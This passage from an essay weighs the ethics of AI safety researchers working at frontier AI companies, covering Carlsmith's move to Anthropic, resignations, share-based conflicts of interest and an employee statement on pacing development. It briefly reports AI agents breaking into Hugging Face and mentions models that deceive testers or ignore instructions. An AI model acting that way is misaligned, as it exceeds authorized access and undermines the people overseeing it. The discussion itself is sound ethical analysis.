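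The answer depends on the kind of safety work. Looking for signs that a model deceives its testers does little for the product and may give the company a reason to delay a release, while training a model to be helpful improves the product much more. A company also has commercial reasons to replace someone who makes its models more helpful, but it might not bother to replace someone whose work mostly produces bad news. So safety researchers may do the most good in the jobs their employer has the least commercial reason to fill. Carlsmith's own job, helping decide how Claude should behave, seems to be a mixed case, because Claude's character is part of what customers pay for.

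Safety staff may also make a company look more careful than it is. Carlsmith admits that his joining could lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and says he published his essay partly to show how far his endorsement goes. The essay helps those who read it, but not a legislator who has only heard that Anthropic employs many people who worry about AI. Researchers reduce this effect when they criticise the company in public, so the objection is strongest against those who have agreed to keep quiet.

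Safety researchers who join a company are no longer available elsewhere. In *Principles for the AGI race*, Saunders warns that if all the talented people go to the AI companies, nobody else will understand the technology well enough to help decide what risks are acceptable. Carlsmith is also concerned that Anthropic is absorbing too many of the people who work on AI safety, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

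### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he worked mostly on the dangers of AI. His new job was to help design Claude's model spec, a document that says how the model should behave. He thinks there is a "double-digit" percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will cause this or play an important part in it. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan to prevent it, and the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AIs solve the problem.

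Carlsmith concedes that a better model spec would do nothing about AIs that ignore their instructions, which probably pose most of the danger. But a model could also do terrible harm by obeying badly chosen instructions, and the spec could matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thought the work suited him, and he wanted to see from the inside what he had been writing about.

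He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. The AI industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. His footnotes weaken this argument. In one, he says that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. In another, he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would severely damage its business. Yet some of the most valuable things it could do, such as abandoning a model that proved too dangerous, might be very expensive.

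Carlsmith also thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if it does more harm than good. He starts from a consequentialist presumption against this, because people who join an organisation should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. A particular person's work can have the opposite effect, but anyone who thinks hers does should allow for bias. Even if her work has good results, a moral constraint might forbid it, or it might be a bad general policy for everyone who reasons as she does. He doesn't try to settle these questions, and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger, do nothing wrong by working on safety at Anthropic.

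This seems the weakest step in the argument, because most of us find it hard to believe that people we know and respect are doing wrong. It is more convincing if we replace his acquaintances with a stranger, such as a safety inspector in a dangerous factory. Few people would say that the inspector may not work there, even if the factory ought to close. But the point about general policy still matters. If several hundred similar people face a choice like Carlsmith's, he should compare Anthropic with all of them to Anthropic with none of them. Without them, the company might be slower and less careful.

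Carlsmith claims that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. One reader said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. But a person can think that an institution should not exist and still work there. For example, a doctor who believes the law should abolish private prisons may reasonably take a job in one, because the prisoners need treatment in the meantime. The doctor's job is easier to defend than Carlsmith's at Anthropic in one respect, because the doctor doesn't help to design the prison.

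Carlsmith thinks that cures and economic growth do not justify the present danger, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligent AI is that someone else might build it otherwise. This is closer to Joseph Rotblat's reason for joining the Manhattan Project than to the replaceability argument, because it depends on what rivals are doing, so it should lapse if they stop. Carlsmith supports a coordinated halt to building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, but he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, since some competitors would carry on.

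He adds that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race anyway, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Readers asked under what conditions dropping out would be right, and whether investors would replace Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Another reader replied that as of November 2024 a trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not dismiss him by themselves, but a large majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

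The reader who found the essay self-defeating also thought it ignored an obvious alternative, which was for Carlsmith to oppose Anthropic from outside by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. His essay does discuss working for restraint from outside, and replies that insiders can promote restraint too, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. He also says that he weighed other jobs, but doesn't explain how. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether he chose well, because a job can be permissible and still be a poor use of someone's abilities.

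### Two people who left, and two who stayed

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's safety teams. While there, he sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, then learned of Hiroshima and knew he had a small share of the responsibility. He hoped he would have left the project, as Rotblat did, or signed Szilard's petition.

Saunders proposed changes at OpenAI and felt its leaders ignored them. He was particularly disturbed by the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels. The highest level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger all of humanity, but the draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release one. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release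 systems at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the group that advised him on safety.

Eventually Saunders lost trust in the leadership and resigned. He had planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. Then he learned that OpenAI expected departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares worth millions of dollars if they refused. It had kept these agreements secret from current employees, and backed down only after they became public.

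Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic much more publicly on 8 September 2026. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, when a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were racing because they thought no rival would be as careful. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected the race to force it to cut corners. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead.

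Fortune (2026) counts this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at such companies since 2023. The responses from people still at Anthropic were more unusual. Hubinger said that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe, and gave the estimate of more than 10 per cent described earlier. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, said in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that more senior employees are generally more worried. He also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted by Nolan).

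Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. But all three men may have acted reasonably, because they had different jobs. If Coxon was right about the race, his work on pretraining was making it faster, so he had good reason to stop. Hubinger's job is to study how AI systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* instead explains the difference as a disagreement about whether the fear of careless rivals is a good enough reason to keep working. That can't be the whole explanation, because someone might reject this reason for building powerful models but accept it for testing them.

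NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that in November Coxon told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. Moving to safety research is a better alternative than the one people usually consider, because he would have stopped doing the work he objected to and kept his influence inside the company. On the other hand, the post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views within about a day. He couldn't have counted on that, and the next person to resign shouldn't expect it.

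By 19 November he thought that only political action would slow the companies down. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he was speaking outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic's shares began trading the same day.

### Shares and other conflicts of interest

Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.3 trillion. Most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *“Dingue” de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Many of them must decide how dangerous the company's products are, or advise those who do.

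For example, a safety researcher who owns shares worth $5 million would lose $500,000 if she recommended a delay that cut the share price by a tenth. When Carlsmith announced his move, a reader told him that someone in such a job shouldn't stand to lose money by judging a model unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to give money away, but he also wanted it for security, freedom in his later career and perhaps children. He promised to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

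Another employee said the value of his shares hardly affected his advice, as far as he could tell. A reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Others thought working among people who share a belief biases people more than owning shares does. That may be true, but it is a reason to deal with both problems. One participant suggested shares could even make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because an employee who called for a costly delay would be losing money along with her colleagues.

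Promising to give the money away does less to remove the conflict of interest than it might seem to. If our researcher has pledged her shares to a malaria charity, a delay would cost the charity $500,000 rather than her, and she may care more about the charity's loss than she would about her own. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. They would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so even those who want to end the conflict will have to wait.

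Carlsmith discusses paying safety staff in cash instead of shares while keeping their total pay as high as that of other researchers. This seems the best available remedy. If safety staff had to give up their shares without extra cash, the job would pay much less than capabilities research, and fewer good researchers would choose it.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he could truthfully say he had nothing to gain from raising its value. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained that he liked money. A few days later, after much mockery, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. Keeping the shares gave people an easy reason to ignore his warnings, though it didn't make the warnings less true. And if he thinks he earned the money by endangering other people, he may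 owe it to them even if he was not to blame when he earned it.

OpenAI's old agreements created a more serious conflict of interest than ordinary share ownership does. An employee whose shares might lose value may be biased about the danger, but she can still describe it. Under the agreements, people risked large losses if they said what they already believed, which also kept that information from everyone else.

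### What those who stay owe

A cook who stays at an AI company owes the public very little beyond doing nothing to hide a danger he learns about. Researchers and executives who stay owe much more, starting with finding out how strong the evidence of safety is. As argued in the previous section, the duty to find out grows with the possible harm and the importance of a person's job.

Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer that its system is safe. A mathematical proof would be best but is probably out of reach for AI. A sound theory of how the system works comes next, followed by a detailed safety argument that is supported by tests and that the scientific community broadly accepts. Arguments that nobody independent has examined rank near the bottom, and the feeling that a system seems fine ranks last. He also distinguishes failures that developers understand and have fixed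 from those they have merely patched. He thinks a patch isn't good enough when lives are at stake, because nobody knows how many similar failures remain.

He also wants the benefits of a dangerous decision to exceed its risks by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, to allow for mistakes. The careful company in the previous section would fail this test, since it prevented only two expected deaths for each one it caused. A margin of ten may be too strict, because waiting for it could also lead to deaths. But a researcher who relies on a margin of two should be able to explain why her estimates couldn't be wrong by a factor of three.

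Staff who find the evidence weak should say so inside the company. This can work, as it did when OpenAI added the promise that Saunders and his colleagues wanted. The level they argued about became important after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Several outside experts thought the company might have reached that level, called Critical, at which it had promised to pause development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time. By then, many or all of the people who had spoken up with Saunders had left.

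Speaking up can also be risky. Zvi's *AI #192* mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. If it fired them for disagreeing with the company, others will be less willing to object. A person with savings and good prospects can take that risk more easily than a junior colleague whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, so more of the duty to speak up falls on senior staff.

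Those who stay also owe the public some candour. Hubinger and Marks were unusually frank, and Carlsmith negotiated for the freedom to be candid before he joined. He needs the company's approval only for writing about his own work there, and says he will have a strong reason to leave if he can't publish as much as he wants to. But warning people about a danger doesn't mean they have agreed to let you create it. A driver whose brakes have failed helps pedestrians by shouting a warning, but he should still stop if he can. Hubinger could reply that he is more like a mechanic trying to mend the brakes while the car is moving. That is a fair reply unless his leaving would make the company slow down.

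Saunders wants companies to write down in advance the conditions under which they would leave the race, such as having a large lead or finding that their rivals have become less dangerous. Companies that left wouldn't need to close, since they could make existing models more reliable without making them more intelligent. Individuals can also decide in advance when to leave. Saunders's own warning signs include learning that managers are hiding important information, watching bad decisions go uncorrected and seeing no way to hold leaders to account. He thinks leaving is then the safest default.

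Writing the conditions down early matters because a company may become more dangerous in small steps, none of which seems worth resigning over. In the Zurich experiment on money and surgery, people who chose repeatedly were more likely to give in at least once. An employee's idea of what is acceptable may also change with the company.

Someone could object that nobody can specify the right conditions in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own view, said that if he ran an AI company, no particular level of AI ability would make him halt development. He would want to know whether the system seemed hostile and how well the company could control it. In doubtful cases, he would ask whether a halt would lead governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. He is probably right that a single threshold would be too crude. But an employee could write down those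 questions, along with the answers that would make her leave, and give the list to a friend outside the industry. The friend could ask whether she is applying the conditions or revising them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They say there is a real risk that AI abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

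The number of signatories later passed 1,300. On the first evening, the signatories included about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that estimated staff sizes from LinkedIn. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists the first 1,134, of whom 267 signed anonymously. Amodei, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Coxon signed, as did a recruiter and several people who appear to work in sales. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

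A statement like this can change what each person owes, even if it changes no policy. Someone who thinks she is the only worried person on her team can reasonably doubt that refusing to do something would achieve anything. Once 546 of her colleagues have signed, she knows she isn't alone. Google and OpenAI staff made a similar point in an earlier letter about military AI, writing that setting companies against each other "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

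The signatories could go further and make a conditional promise. A capabilities researcher might promise to stop working on AI systems that design their successors if 500 researchers at several companies promise the same. If too few join, she can carry on working and has given up very little, and if enough join, she stops along with a group that the companies would struggle to replace. Being unable to change anything by herself is a good reason not to resign alone, but it doesn't justify refusing a promise that applies only when she wouldn't be alone. She might still refuse because she fears losing her job, or because she thinks companies outside the agreement would take the lead.

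Signing the actual statement commits nobody to anything of this kind. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, said that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". If he finds one anyway and uses it, his signature won't make the resulting model any safer. So signing doesn't reduce a person's responsibility for her work. It does partly answer the separate charge that she knew of a danger and kept quiet, though less well if she signed anonymously. It also makes ignorance a very poor excuse, because she has signed a description of the risk.

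Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks the danger is much greater than the statement implies, complained that it was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement that began with the bridge's benefits for commuters would impress nobody. Zvi replied that the mild wording had allowed so many people to sign. Both could be right, since a weaker statement with a thousand names may achieve more than a stronger one with fifty, even though it reveals less about what each signatory believes.

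How much signing counts also depends on what else the person could do. For the recruiter, it may have been the most useful step available. Coxon resigned six weeks after signing. Amodei runs one of the companies in the race, so asking the government for help was one of the smallest steps he could take. In September, the state legislators behind three AI safety laws published what amounted to a reply through the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to agree among themselves immediately on a way to pace development. The staff had asked the government to act and the legislators were asking the companies, so each side could have spent years waiting for the other. A chief executive can do more about that than a cook can, because he can call his rivals directly.
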